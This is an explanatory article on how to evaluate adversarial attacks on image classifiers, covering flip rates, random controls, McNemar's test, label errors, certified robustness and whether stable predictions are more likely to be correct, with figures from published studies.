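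Some models give random output because they sample their answers or because a defence adds noise. Suppose a model answers "cat" 90% of the time and "fox" 10% of the time on a clean photograph. Two clean runs will disagree 18% of the time, so comparing one clean run with one altered run could give a flip rate of 18% even if the alteration has no effect. To account for this, the evaluator can run each clean input many times, take the most frequent answer as the clean class, and report how often fresh clean runs differ from it. The evaluator also needs to run each altered input many times.

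Another solution is to remove the randomness. Nam and colleagues had their models choose the most probable next token at every step instead of sampling. Wani and colleagues computed the model's probability for each option and took the most probable one.

Random changes of the same size as the attack serve as a control by showing how many flips come from disturbing the input at all. Three papers include this comparison. The third, *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), computes one pattern per class.

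| Experiment | Optimised attack | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, one network | 85% | 10% |
| *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, several networks | 34–51% | 8–10% |
| Lemeire and colleagues, one network | 69.1% | 7.4% |

The control in the last row places the same reflectors at random, and the figures are success rates on correctly classified inputs. In each experiment the optimised attack does far better than the control, so its success does not come merely from the size of the disturbance. To find the share of images that only the attack can flip, the evaluator has to compare the two results for each image. Subtracting the control's success rate from the attack's does not give this share, because some images may flip under the control but not under the attack.

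Random noise can obey the same L-infinity limit as an attack and still be smaller in L2 size. If each pixel value's change is drawn uniformly between −8/255 and +8/255, the noise has only about 58% of the L2 size of an attack that moves every pixel value by the full 8/255. A fairer control would also move every pixel value by 8/255 and choose only the direction at random. If the attack has ten restarts and the evaluator counts any success, the noise should also get ten draws.

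Evaluators should report the number of restarts because extra attempts can improve the result without any change in the method. Stefanopoulos and Voskou ran 150 rounds of 20 parallel searches, some starting from the original data and others from mixtures of examples or from the best result so far. The fooling ratio reached 100% within a few rounds, and the remaining rounds mainly reduced the average size of the changes, from about 0.002 to about 0.0012. The competition's score rewarded both a high fooling ratio and small changes, so a single round scored 0.956 and the full procedure scored 0.9756.

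When an attack is built on one model and tested on another (a transfer attack), the evaluator must state which model's clean predictions are the reference. To measure flips in the tested model, the evaluator has to use that model's own clean predictions. If the two models predict different classes for 15% of clean photographs, comparing the second model's predictions with the first model's clean classes gives an apparent flip rate of 15% before anyone has altered an image.

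The choice of reference prediction affects how readers can interpret results such as those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who tested each universal pattern on six networks. A pattern built on VGG-19 had a fooling rate of 77.8% on that network and 53.6% on GoogLeNet. A pattern built on GoogLeNet had a rate of 78.9% on its own network and 39.8% on VGG-19. They define the fooling rate relative to the tested network's own predictions on clean images, so disagreements between the networks on those images do not inflate these figures.

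### How precise is a flip rate of 63%?

A different sample of 1,000 photographs would give a slightly different flip rate. If the photographs are a random sample, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

flip rate ± 1.96 × square root of ( flip rate × (1 − flip rate) / N )

A flip rate of 63% on 1,000 images has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 1,000), or about 3.0 points, so the interval runs from 60% to 66%. The success rate on correct inputs is less precise because it uses only 800 images, and its interval runs from about 56.6% to 63.4%.

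N has to be the number of independent images. The results of Wani and colleagues suggest that altered versions of one photograph tend to flip together, so 20 versions of each of 1,000 photographs are not 20,000 independent trials. A simple remedy is to resample the photographs many times with replacement, keeping all versions of each one together, and recompute the flip rate each time. The spread of these rates shows the uncertainty.

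The interval applies only to this attack on similar photographs. A stronger attack might flip more of them within the same budget.

For the change in accuracy, the usual tool is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 for paired comparisons. It uses only the pairs in which the model is right once and wrong once. If the alteration had no overall effect on accuracy, these pairs should split about evenly between the two directions, like tosses of a fair coin. With the larger samples for which the approximation works, the test statistic is

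χ² = ( |right to wrong − wrong to right| − 1 )² / ( right to wrong + wrong to right )

The invented test has 480 changes in one direction and 60 in the other, so χ² = 419² / 540, or about 325. Chance would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so it is not a plausible explanation for this fall in accuracy. The paired 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 38.3 to 45.7 percentage points.

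When there are few such pairs, the evaluator should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) uses the test to compare classifiers and switches to the exact version when there are fewer than 25 pairs.

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) uses two classifiers, with accuracies of 99.7% and 99.6% on 10,000 inputs, to show why overall accuracy is not enough. In one version, only the first classifier is right on 11 inputs, and only the second is right on 1. The exact test gives a probability of about 0.006 for a split at least this uneven. In the other version, the counts are 25 and 15, which raises the probability to about 0.15 without changing either accuracy. The same calculation can compare one classifier's results on clean and altered inputs.

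A small test set can easily miss a real change. In a worked example in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), McNemar's test on 500 inputs has about a 25% chance of detecting the assumed difference between two classifiers, compared with nearly 80% on 2,000 inputs.

When a strong attack is run on an accurate model, the change in accuracy is almost certain to be statistically significant, so the test adds little. In the invented example, the model started with 800 correct predictions and 200 wrong ones. Even if the attack had made 30% of the correct predictions wrong and 30% of the wrong ones correct, the counts would have been 240 and 60, and χ² would have been about 107. The test is more useful for the random-noise control or for natural alterations, where the change in accuracy may be small enough to be due to chance.

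McNemar's test also does not measure how stable the predictions are. It leaves out the 90 flips between wrong classes, and flips in opposite directions cancel. For the 2,821 and 2,690 changes that Wani and colleagues counted, χ² is about 3.07, below the usual threshold. Even that figure is probably too high, because the calculation treats repeated trials on the same images as independent. The test shows no clear change in accuracy, although more than 5,500 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

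## Does a flip show that the clean class was the true label?

No. The test for a flip is h(x') ≠ h(x), which compares two outputs of the model and has no term for c, the truth. In the running example, the model predicts cat for the clean photograph and fox for the altered one. If the change is too small to alter what the photograph shows, that pair of predictions fits any animal:

| The animal is a | Clean prediction: cat | Altered prediction: fox | What the attack did |
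|---|---|---|---|
| cat | right | wrong | caused an error |
| fox | wrong | right | corrected an error |
| dog | wrong | wrong | exchanged one error for another |

When an attack flips a model's prediction on an image from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the true label could be the clean class, the new class, or one of the other 998, in which case both predictions are wrong. The flip does not rule out any of these possibilities, though they are not equally likely.

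Shuffling all the labels in a dataset lowers the model's measured accuracy to roughly chance. It does not change the flip rate under a prediction-stability attack, because neither the attack nor the flip count uses labels.

### Did the attack move the model off the right answer?

The flip does not show that cat was the true label, though it can seem to. The attacker altered only one of the two photographs, so the prediction on the other looks correct. The attacker also had to search for a way to lower the model's confidence in cat, which suggests that something in the picture supported that class.

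A flip doesn't show that the clean class was the true label, because the attack also works in reverse. If adding a perturbation to a photograph changes the model's prediction from cat to fox, an attacker who starts with the altered photograph can subtract the perturbation and flip the prediction to cat within the same budget. If a flip showed that the starting class was right, the first attack would prove that the animal is a cat and the second would prove that it is a fox.

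The clean photograph resembles the data on which developers trained and tested the model, which is a good reason to trust the model's prediction on it more than its prediction on the attacked version. That trust rests on the model's measured accuracy on labeled clean photographs, so it would be equally justified if nobody had run the attack.

In many papers, every flip starts from the recorded label because the researchers first discard the images that the model misclassifies. This filtering requires labels, so when someone runs the same attack on unlabelled photographs, a flip may start from a wrong class.

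### How likely is it that the clean class was right?

A flip could still be evidence about the clean class without proving anything. The invented test on 1,000 photographs gives these figures:

| Photographs | Number | Clean class correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Prediction flipped | 630 | 480 | 76% |
| Prediction did not flip | 370 | 320 | 86% |

Here a flip counts slightly against the clean class, since it lowers the probability that the class was correct from 80% to 76%.

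The direction depends on whether the attack flips correct or incorrect predictions more often. In this test, it flipped 60% of the correct ones and 75% of the incorrect ones. In terms of odds:

odds after a flip = odds before × (flip rate if correct / flip rate if wrong) = 4 × 0.60/0.75 = 3.2

Odds of 3.2 to 1 are a probability of 76%. A flip would not be evidence about whether the clean class was the true label if the two flip rates were equal, as they are when an attack is strong enough to flip every prediction.

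If correct predictions flipped more often than incorrect ones, a flip would instead be evidence that the clean class was correct. Suppose only 20 of the 200 misclassified photographs had flipped. The clean class would then be correct in 480 of 500 flips, or 96%, but in only 64% of the photographs that did not flip. A model could behave like this if its mistakes were unusually confident, for example because it had learned to call every animal in snow a dog.

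A label-based attack that checks for success before its first step leaves misclassified photographs unchanged, so whenever it flips a prediction, the clean class was the recorded label. An observer can infer this from the flip only because the attacker consulted the label.

An evaluator without labels for the individual photographs cannot tell which case applies. If they know only that the model is 80% accurate and that 63% of its predictions flipped, the share of flips that started from a correct prediction could be anywhere from 68% to 100%.

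### The same calculation on real networks

*Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports enough rates to repeat the calculation with real results. The paper studies attacks that train a network, called a generator, to produce a perturbation for any image in a single pass. The generator learns, without labels, to push one model's internal representation of the altered image away from that of the clean image. The paper then tests the altered images on other models.

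They also propose a measure called the accidental correction rate, the share of originally misclassified inputs that the attack causes the model to classify correctly. In one example, a model mistakes a pelagic cormorant for an albatross, and the attack changes the prediction to pelagic cormorant.

An existing attack flipped 24.0% of the predictions of an adversarially trained Inception v3 network with 76.3% clean accuracy. About 11.4% of all images went from right to wrong, about 9.0% went from one wrong class to another, and about 3.6% went from wrong to right. The attack's accidental correction rate, which is the share of originally misclassified images that it corrected, was 15.3%.

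The published rates for this attack give the following probabilities for three adversarially trained networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Clean class correct, given a flip | Clean class correct, given no flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 76.3% | 47.5% | 85.4% |
| Vision transformer | 48.8% | 22.5% | 57.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 58.4% | 30.9% | 65.1% |

On all three models, a flip is much stronger evidence against the clean class being the true label than it was in the invented test. Fewer than half the flips started from a correct prediction, and on the vision transformer fewer than a quarter did. The attack flipped 15% of Inception v3's correct predictions and about 53% of its incorrect ones.

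These networks were trained to resist attack, and the generator that produced the perturbations had no access to the networks. A stronger attack would flip more of the correct predictions, bringing the share in the third column closer to clean accuracy.

### Corrections made with the label

An attacker who knows the label can correct a model's mistakes on purpose. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) calls the results "hypocritical examples". Each starts as a misclassified input, which the attacker alters within the budget until the model predicts the recorded label.

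They consider an attacker who tampers with the data used to approve a model, so that a poor model passes its test and then fails in use. In their example, an attacker disguised as a road cleaner subtly alters the signs along a test route for self-driving cars.

The method reverses PGD so that each step lowers the loss on the recorded label. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 100%, and that of a ResNet-18 trained on data with 90% noisy labels from 9.8% to 100.0%. The accuracy of a small untrained network rose from 8.56% to 99.56%, although two larger untrained networks reached only 57% and 41%.

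They also ran ordinary label-based attacks with the same budget. The results for a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, show how little a flip can reveal:

| Training data | Clean accuracy | After an attack away from the label | After an attack towards the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct images and labels | 95.41% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| Random labels | 10.21% | 0.00% | 100.00% |

In both rows, an attacker can make essentially every correct prediction wrong and every wrong prediction correct, so both networks have a flip within the budget for essentially every image. The clean class is the true label for about 95% of those images on one network and about 10% on the other, so an evaluator cannot tell which network they have from the existence of a flip.

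Adversarial training reduces the risk of hypocritical examples but does not remove it. On adversarially trained networks, Tao and colleagues found that attacks towards the correct class succeeded much more often than targeted attacks towards a wrong one.

### Corrections that nobody aimed for

A prediction-stability attack doesn't use the true label, so it can correct a misclassification only by chance. *AdCorDA* (Shen, Edalati and colleagues, 2024) compares such corrections with deliberate ones. To improve a trained classifier, it alters the training images that the classifier still misclassifies until the classifier gets them right, then uses the altered images in another round of training.

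One of their attacks is a prediction-stability attack. These are the numbers of misclassified training images that each method corrected for a ResNet-34:

| Direction of the attack | CIFAR-10 (80 images) | CIFAR-100 (2,538 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the label, many steps (DDN) | 80 (100%) | 2,538 (100%) |
| Towards the label, one step | 53 (66%) | 1,207 (48%) |
| Away from the clean class | 46 (58%) | 655 (26%) |
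| Towards the least likely class | 25 (31%) | 370 (15%) |
| None: random black and white pixels | 23 (29%) | 118 (5%) |

The prediction-stability attack corrected 26% of the misclassified CIFAR-100 images, whereas flipping each prediction to a random other class would have corrected about 1%. The attack probably did better because the model often scores the correct class nearly as high as the wrong class it predicts.

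That 26% may overestimate the usual rate. The figures are averages over three random splits of the data. Shen and colleagues left out two other splits because some attacks, including this one, mostly failed to correct any images on them. The rate also varies between networks, and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 it was only 11%.

With the best attack, the further training raised the ResNet-34's test accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.41% to 83.64%. Dropping the misclassified images instead raised it to 82.98%, so the corrected images account for little of the gain.

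Corrections also occur without an attack. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested three models that receive a screenshot and an instruction, such as to click the "Submit" button, and return the point to click. A prediction is right if the point falls inside the correct element. They used 390 screenshots of web pages and changed each page in several ways, without searching for changes that would cause errors. They tested each model with two kinds of instruction, and with and without written reasoning, which gives 4,680 before-and-after pairs for each change.

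| Change to the page | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New visual style and button order | 378 | 320 | 698 |
| Browser zoom of 70% | 485 | 241 | 726 |

The new style changed 14.9% of the outcomes, and nearly half of those changes were improvements. The original prediction was right in 54% of the pairs that changed, compared with about 69% of all pairs. In this study, a flip means only a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Also counting changes from one wrong point to another would lower the 54%.

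The zoom was more harmful, making two clicks worse for every one it improved. Even so, someone who saw only that the model clicked somewhere else after the zoom could not tell whether its original click was right.

### What would show that the clean class was right?

Whether the clean class was right depends on what the photograph shows, so the evidence has to come from outside the model. It could be the judgement of a person who has not seen the model's prediction, or a record of how the photograph was taken.

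*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes an ImageNet photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper that actually shows a sidewinder, a different snake that looks almost identical to non-experts. Looking at the picture was not enough to establish this, and the researchers confirmed it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah. No pattern of flips could have shown which label was correct.

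If the label comes from the model under test, the model's agreement with it is little evidence that the model is right. Volkov and colleagues warn that when models annotate the benchmarks meant to evaluate them, those benchmarks may measure consistency with the annotating model instead of real ability. They showed their own annotators suggestions from several models, without naming the models, and acknowledge that this may have influenced some decisions.

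Model suggestions also help correct human mistakes, so removing them has a downside. In an earlier case study of difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time. An evaluator can keep some of this benefit by taking suggestions only from models other than the one under test. The labels would still not be fully independent of the tested model, since different models can make the same mistake.

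### How often are the labels themselves wrong?

A label-based attack treats the recorded label as the truth, even when that label is wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets and had people check them. They estimate that, on average across the ten sets, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong.

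The error rate is much higher in newer audits of ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues re-annotated all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses the same annotations, sets aside the uncertain cases and gets 11.1%. An older human relabelling gives 15.7%, and the two relabellings disagree on 14% of images about whether the original label is right. An independent label is therefore strong evidence of the true class, but not proof. The problem is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where 0.8% of test labels differ from the most common answer among about 50 people.

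Many ImageNet photographs also have more than one correct label. Volkov and colleagues found objects from several classes in 33.3% of the images. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a computer keyboard, a desk and a cellular telephone. If an attack changes the prediction from "computer mouse" to "computer keyboard", both predictions are correct, but an evaluator who uses the original label counts the second as an error.

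Wrong labels are most common among images that models appear to get wrong. Guo finds that a ResNet-50 disagrees with the recorded label on about a quarter of the ImageNet validation images, and that 28% of those labels are wrong. Among the images where all 66 classifiers in one group disagree with the recorded label, 61% of the labels are wrong.

Keeping only images that the model classifies "correctly" reduces the problem but does not remove it. Guo's figures imply that the ResNet-50 and the label are both wrong on roughly 5% of the images where they agree.

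A wrong label can turn the result of an attack upside down:

- The animal is a cat and the model predicts cat, but the dataset says fox. A label-based attack counts the correct prediction as an error and may report success without changing the photograph. If a prediction-stability attack then flips the prediction to fox, the evaluator records a correction, although the attack has caused an error.
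- The animal is a cat, but both the model and the dataset say fox. If either attack flips the prediction to cat, the evaluator records a new error, although the model is now right.

An experiment by Guo shows how easily a model can be made to predict a wrong label. Guo took the images on which the ResNet-50 disagreed with the recorded label and ran the model on 324 crops of each. At least one crop produced the recorded label for 90% of the images where that label was right. The same happened for 78% of the images where it was wrong, perhaps because the crop framed a similar-looking object.

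About a quarter of the apparent corrections in that experiment therefore changed the model's prediction to a class that the photograph does not show. Jeong and colleagues also score their attacks against dataset labels, so some of the accidental corrections they count on ImageNet may be new errors.

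## Does a prediction that survives attack deserve more trust?

Surviving an attack does not alone make a prediction more trustworthy. A model that predicts "cat" for every photograph never changes its prediction, so every attack on it fails at any budget. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test photographs show cats. The model's flip rate is 0%, and so is the attack's success rate on correctly classified photographs. The model's errors show up only in its accuracy and robust accuracy, which are both 10% because they count correct predictions across all 1,000 photographs.

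A less extreme classifier can have the same fault if it ignores most of its input. *ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions* (Ibrahim and Salama, 2026) compares ways of identifying which of seven ciphers produced an encrypted file. One is a fixed rule, modelled on the answers of language models, that uses only the file's size. For example, the rule predicts the AES family if the size in bytes is a multiple of 16. Another is a random forest, which combines many decision trees and also uses statistics of the file's bytes.

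The researchers altered 700 files in ways that left the cipher unchanged and counted how often the model's prediction changed. They used fixed or random alterations and did not search for ones that would change the prediction.

| | Size rule | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips: ten random bytes changed | 0% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Flips: 16 zero bytes at the start | 0% | 76.1% | 48.3% |
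| Flips: 16 zero bytes at the end | 0% | 71.4% | 44.8% |
| Flips: file size changed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on unaltered files | 44.4–51.4% | 61.6% | 43.4% |

The random forest is the most accurate of the three and flips most often when the content changes. The size rule never flips in those tests because it doesn't use the content, and Ibrahim and Salama call its robustness vacuous. It flips every time the file size changes, so its stability depends entirely on which alterations the evaluator tries. A high flip rate doesn't indicate accuracy either, since logistic regression flips on nearly half the files with added zeros and is slightly less accurate than the size rule.

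### When the prediction ought to change

If an alteration turns an image of a cat into an image of a fox, a model that still predicts "cat" has survived the attack but is now wrong. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call such an input an invariance-based adversarial example. When attacks are scored by whether the prediction changes, this input is recorded as a failed attack, so the model's error counts in its favor.

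A classifier that rounds every pixel of a handwritten digit to black or white before classifying it is very stable, because most small changes disappear in the rounding. But faint strokes that turn a one into a four for a human reader can disappear too. The classifier then receives exactly the same image as before and makes the same prediction.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended this work with a larger study on MNIST. To alter a digit, the algorithm takes training images of other digits, applies small rotations and shifts, and finds the one closest to the original. It then moves the original towards that match within the budget. The algorithm does not use the model under test. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

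Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

| Alteration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels changed by any amount (26 on average when successful) | 55% |
| L-infinity budget of 0.3, by algorithm | 21% |
| L-infinity budget of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity budget of 0.4, by algorithm | 37% |
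| L-infinity budget of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

They then ran several models on the images whose digit had changed according to the human raters. At a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label on 33% of them. A network adversarially trained to resist changes of that size agreed with it on none. These percentages come from small sets of images, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with increasing budgets, and the larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people on these images.

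One of the models came with a mathematical proof that at least 87% of its predictions on the MNIST test set were right and would stay the same under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images the algorithm altered within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with the human labels 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. A model that never changed its answer would score about the same, because people had changed theirs on 37% of the first set and 88% of the second. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as the right answer even where people now see another digit.

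A smaller budget rules out invariance-based examples if no alteration within it can change the true class. But the distance to the nearest input of another class varies from image to image, and the size of an alteration in pixel space is a poor guide to whether it changes the class. Tramèr and colleagues show two alterations of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch with the same L2 size. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that leaves it recognisable. A model whose prediction stays the same under every change of that size will give the pineapple image the same label as the original photograph.

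A better measure of distance would solve this, but they prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task. A perfect measure would always place inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes, so anyone who had it could classify any input correctly by giving it the class of its nearest labelled neighbour.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the fault because datasets rarely contain such borderline images. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit eight fairly well, even after changes of 0.4. A model can rely on this count and score well on the test set, although having many bright pixels does not make a digit an eight.

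A budget of 0.4 is far larger than the 8/255 (about 0.031) common for colour photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that models certified or trained at that smaller budget make the same mistake. But the gap is narrower for some defences. Tramèr and colleagues cite attempts to make CIFAR-10 models resist changes of 32/255, and a separate finding that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead human labellers on the same dataset.

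### What a certificate covers

When an attack fails, the evaluator learns only that this attack did not find an alteration that changes the prediction. A certificate is stronger because it proves that no such alteration exists within a stated budget.

Randomized smoothing, a widely used method, provides certificates for networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier and build a new one from it. To classify a photograph, the smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to it many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, no alteration with an L2 size below R can change that answer, where

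R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here p_A is the probability that the original classifier gives the top class on a noisy copy, and p_B is the same probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1:

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

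The two-class case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the original classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "cat". Cohen and colleagues prove that an attacker can succeed with the smallest change when the boundary between cat and fox is flat. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the cat side of a flat boundary, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the photograph, a distance of 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. An attacker who moves the photograph by less than that leaves more than half the noisy copies on the cat side, so the smoothed classifier still predicts "cat".

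An L2 change of 0.64 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour photograph would alter each value by about 0.0017, or less than half a step on the scale from 0 to 255.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and a tiny change to the input may still change the original classifier's prediction. The evaluator has to estimate the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance, set in advance, of being wrong.

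The formula does not use the true class. If the photograph shows a fox and the original classifier predicts "cat" on 90% of noisy copies, the smoothed classifier's wrong prediction gets a certificate of the same radius. The radius can grow without limit only as p_A approaches 1, which requires the original classifier to predict the same class almost everywhere, so a model that always predicts "cat" has the largest possible certificate.

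To turn certificates into a measure of correctness, an evaluator needs labels. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the prediction matches the label and the radius is large enough. These are the approximate results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, with the best σ for each radius:

| σ | Accuracy on clean images | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
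| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

At a radius of 0.5, 18% of images have a correct prediction without a large enough certificate, and 33% have a wrong prediction. Some of the wrong predictions may have certificates of that radius, but certified accuracy does not count them. More noise allows larger certificates, but raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowers clean accuracy from 67% to 44%.

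### Training a model to be stable

If stability and correctness are separate properties, a developer can try to improve each one directly. TRADES, a training method by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, does this by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs that are misclassified either when clean or after some alteration within the budget:

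robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the error rate on clean inputs. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for some alteration within the budget to change the prediction.

In the invented test on 1,000 photographs, the model misclassified 200 clean images and the attack flipped 480 of the correct predictions. The natural error is 20%, the boundary error is at least 48%, and the robust error is at least 68%. The boundary error excludes the 150 flips that started from a wrong prediction, because those images already count as natural errors.

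Zhang and colleagues use a simple example to show that reducing one of the two parts can increase the other. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates between negative and positive in stripes as wide as the attack budget.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on clean inputs | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

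As in Gourdeau and colleagues' odd-or-even example, the constant classifier has the lower robust error because the definition keeps the clean input's label even when an alteration changes the true class.

For two classes, TRADES trains a model to minimise the average of

φ( f(x) · y ) + max over x' of φ( f(x) · f(x') / λ )

Here f(x) is the model's score, which is positive for one class and negative for the other, and y is the label, either +1 or −1. The loss φ gets smaller as its argument grows. The first term is small when the score and the label have the same sign, so the prediction is right. The second is small when the scores on the clean and altered inputs have the same sign, so the prediction is stable. A smaller λ gives more weight to stability. In the striped example, the solution approaches the constant classifier as λ approaches 0 and the perfect classifier as λ grows without limit.

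The stability term does not contain y, so a developer can also compute it on unlabelled photographs, as in virtual adversarial training.

The stability term can reduce boundary error by pushing the decision boundary away from the data. Zhang and colleagues report robust accuracy of about 57% under white-box attack, compared with at most about 47% for a group of earlier defences. But *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) explains that TRADES draws the clean and altered outputs together whether or not the clean prediction is correct. If the model classifies a photograph of a fox as a cat, the term rewards it for classifying the altered photograph as a cat too. According to the same paper, a later method called MART treats misclassified inputs separately for this reason.

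In the invented test, if training removed every flip and left the clean predictions unchanged, robust accuracy would rise from 32% to 80%. It could not go higher, because the 200 wrong predictions would be stable but still wrong. Only the first term, which uses the label, pushes the model to correct them.

With many classes, the term may not concentrate on the top-1 class. *THAT* (2021) notes that TRADES then uses the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and that classes with almost no probability can account for most of that divergence. Much of the training can then go toward classes that were never likely to overtake the clean class.

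### Stability as partial evidence

Stability is still some evidence that a prediction is right. In the invented test, and on the three networks that Jeong and colleagues attacked, predictions that did not flip were right more often than the average prediction, so a cautious user might trust them more. But models also tend to be more confident when they are right, and reading the confidence takes a single run of the model. A stability test is therefore useful here only if it adds information that the confidence doesn't provide.

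Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this with a method called the Decision Consistency Framework. It makes six altered copies of each image:

- a rotation of 2 degrees;
- a 10% increase in brightness;
- a 10% increase in contrast;
- faint random noise;
- a slight blur;
- JPEG compression.

These are mild alterations with preset strengths, not optimised attacks. The framework measures label stability, the share of altered copies that keep the clean prediction, and the average change in the model's top confidence. It combines the two with equal weight into a consistency score.

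Their explanation of what such a test can add starts from an inequality. If an alteration flips a prediction, then

clean margin ≤ √2 × size of the change in the logits

where the size is the ordinary straight-line distance between the clean and altered logits. For fox to overtake cat, the fall in cat's logit plus the rise in fox's must at least equal the margin. For a given total size of change, that sum is largest when the two logits move by equal amounts in opposite directions, and it is then √2 times the size.

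In the running example, the logits move from (2.0, 1.5, 0.0) to (1.4, 1.7, 0.1). The size of this change is about 0.64, and √2 times that is about 0.91, more than the margin of 0.5. A change smaller than about 0.35 could not have flipped this prediction. The inequality holds for any model and any alteration, including an optimised attack.

Whether a prediction flips therefore depends on its margin and on how the logits move. The user already knows the margin from the clean run. A stability test can add information about correctness only if the logits of right and wrong predictions tend to move differently from the same clean values. Kalita and Singh prove that otherwise no score that includes stability can rank predictions better than the best score based on the clean logits alone.

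They tested this on 84 runs by grouping images with similar margins and measuring how well the size of the logit change separated right predictions from wrong ones. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one (with ties counting half), was 0.515, compared with 0.5 for chance. On clean images, the alterations changed the logits for right and wrong predictions by about the same amount.

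The comparison of complete scores agrees with this. "Pretrained" here means that only the last layer was trained on the task.

| Models | Confidence | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Pretrained vision transformers | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |

A prediction whose label is stable under attack is somewhat more likely to be right, but confidence predicts correctness better than label stability in every row. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, label stability's AUROC fell to 0.508, almost exactly chance. Adding label stability to a predictor that already used confidence and margin raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

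An evaluator who sees only the top-1 class cannot read the confidence or the margin, so label stability may be among the few signs of reliability available. If the evaluator also sees the probabilities, averaging the model's confidence over altered copies is a better use of the extra runs. This average reached 0.939 on the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10.

These results do not show whether surviving an optimised attack such as PGD adds information. An attacker chooses the change to each image, so right and wrong predictions with the same margin might survive at different rates. Kalita and Singh did not use survival under PGD as a score.

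The inequality also gives a certificate that needs no labels:

1. Run the model on a set of unlabelled images and their six altered copies.
2. For each image, multiply the largest change in the logits by √2.
3. Choose a threshold that about 95% of these values do not exceed.
4. Certify any new image whose clean margin is above the threshold.

If the new images resemble the earlier ones, the probability that an image is certified and its prediction then changes under any of the six alterations is at most 5%. The actual rate averaged 0.02%. The method certified 23.2% of images, and the model was right on 98.9% of those, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The model was more accurate on certified images because the certificate selects images with a large margin. The certificate does not cover other alterations, and an attacker could still change a certified prediction.

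### Stable mistakes

In one of the datasets, OCTMNIST, the models sort scans of the retina into four classes. A pretrained ResNet-18 was right on 62.9% of the test scans, yet its predictions survived 91.3% of the alterations. (The rotation had no effect on these small images, so one of the six could not cause a flip.)

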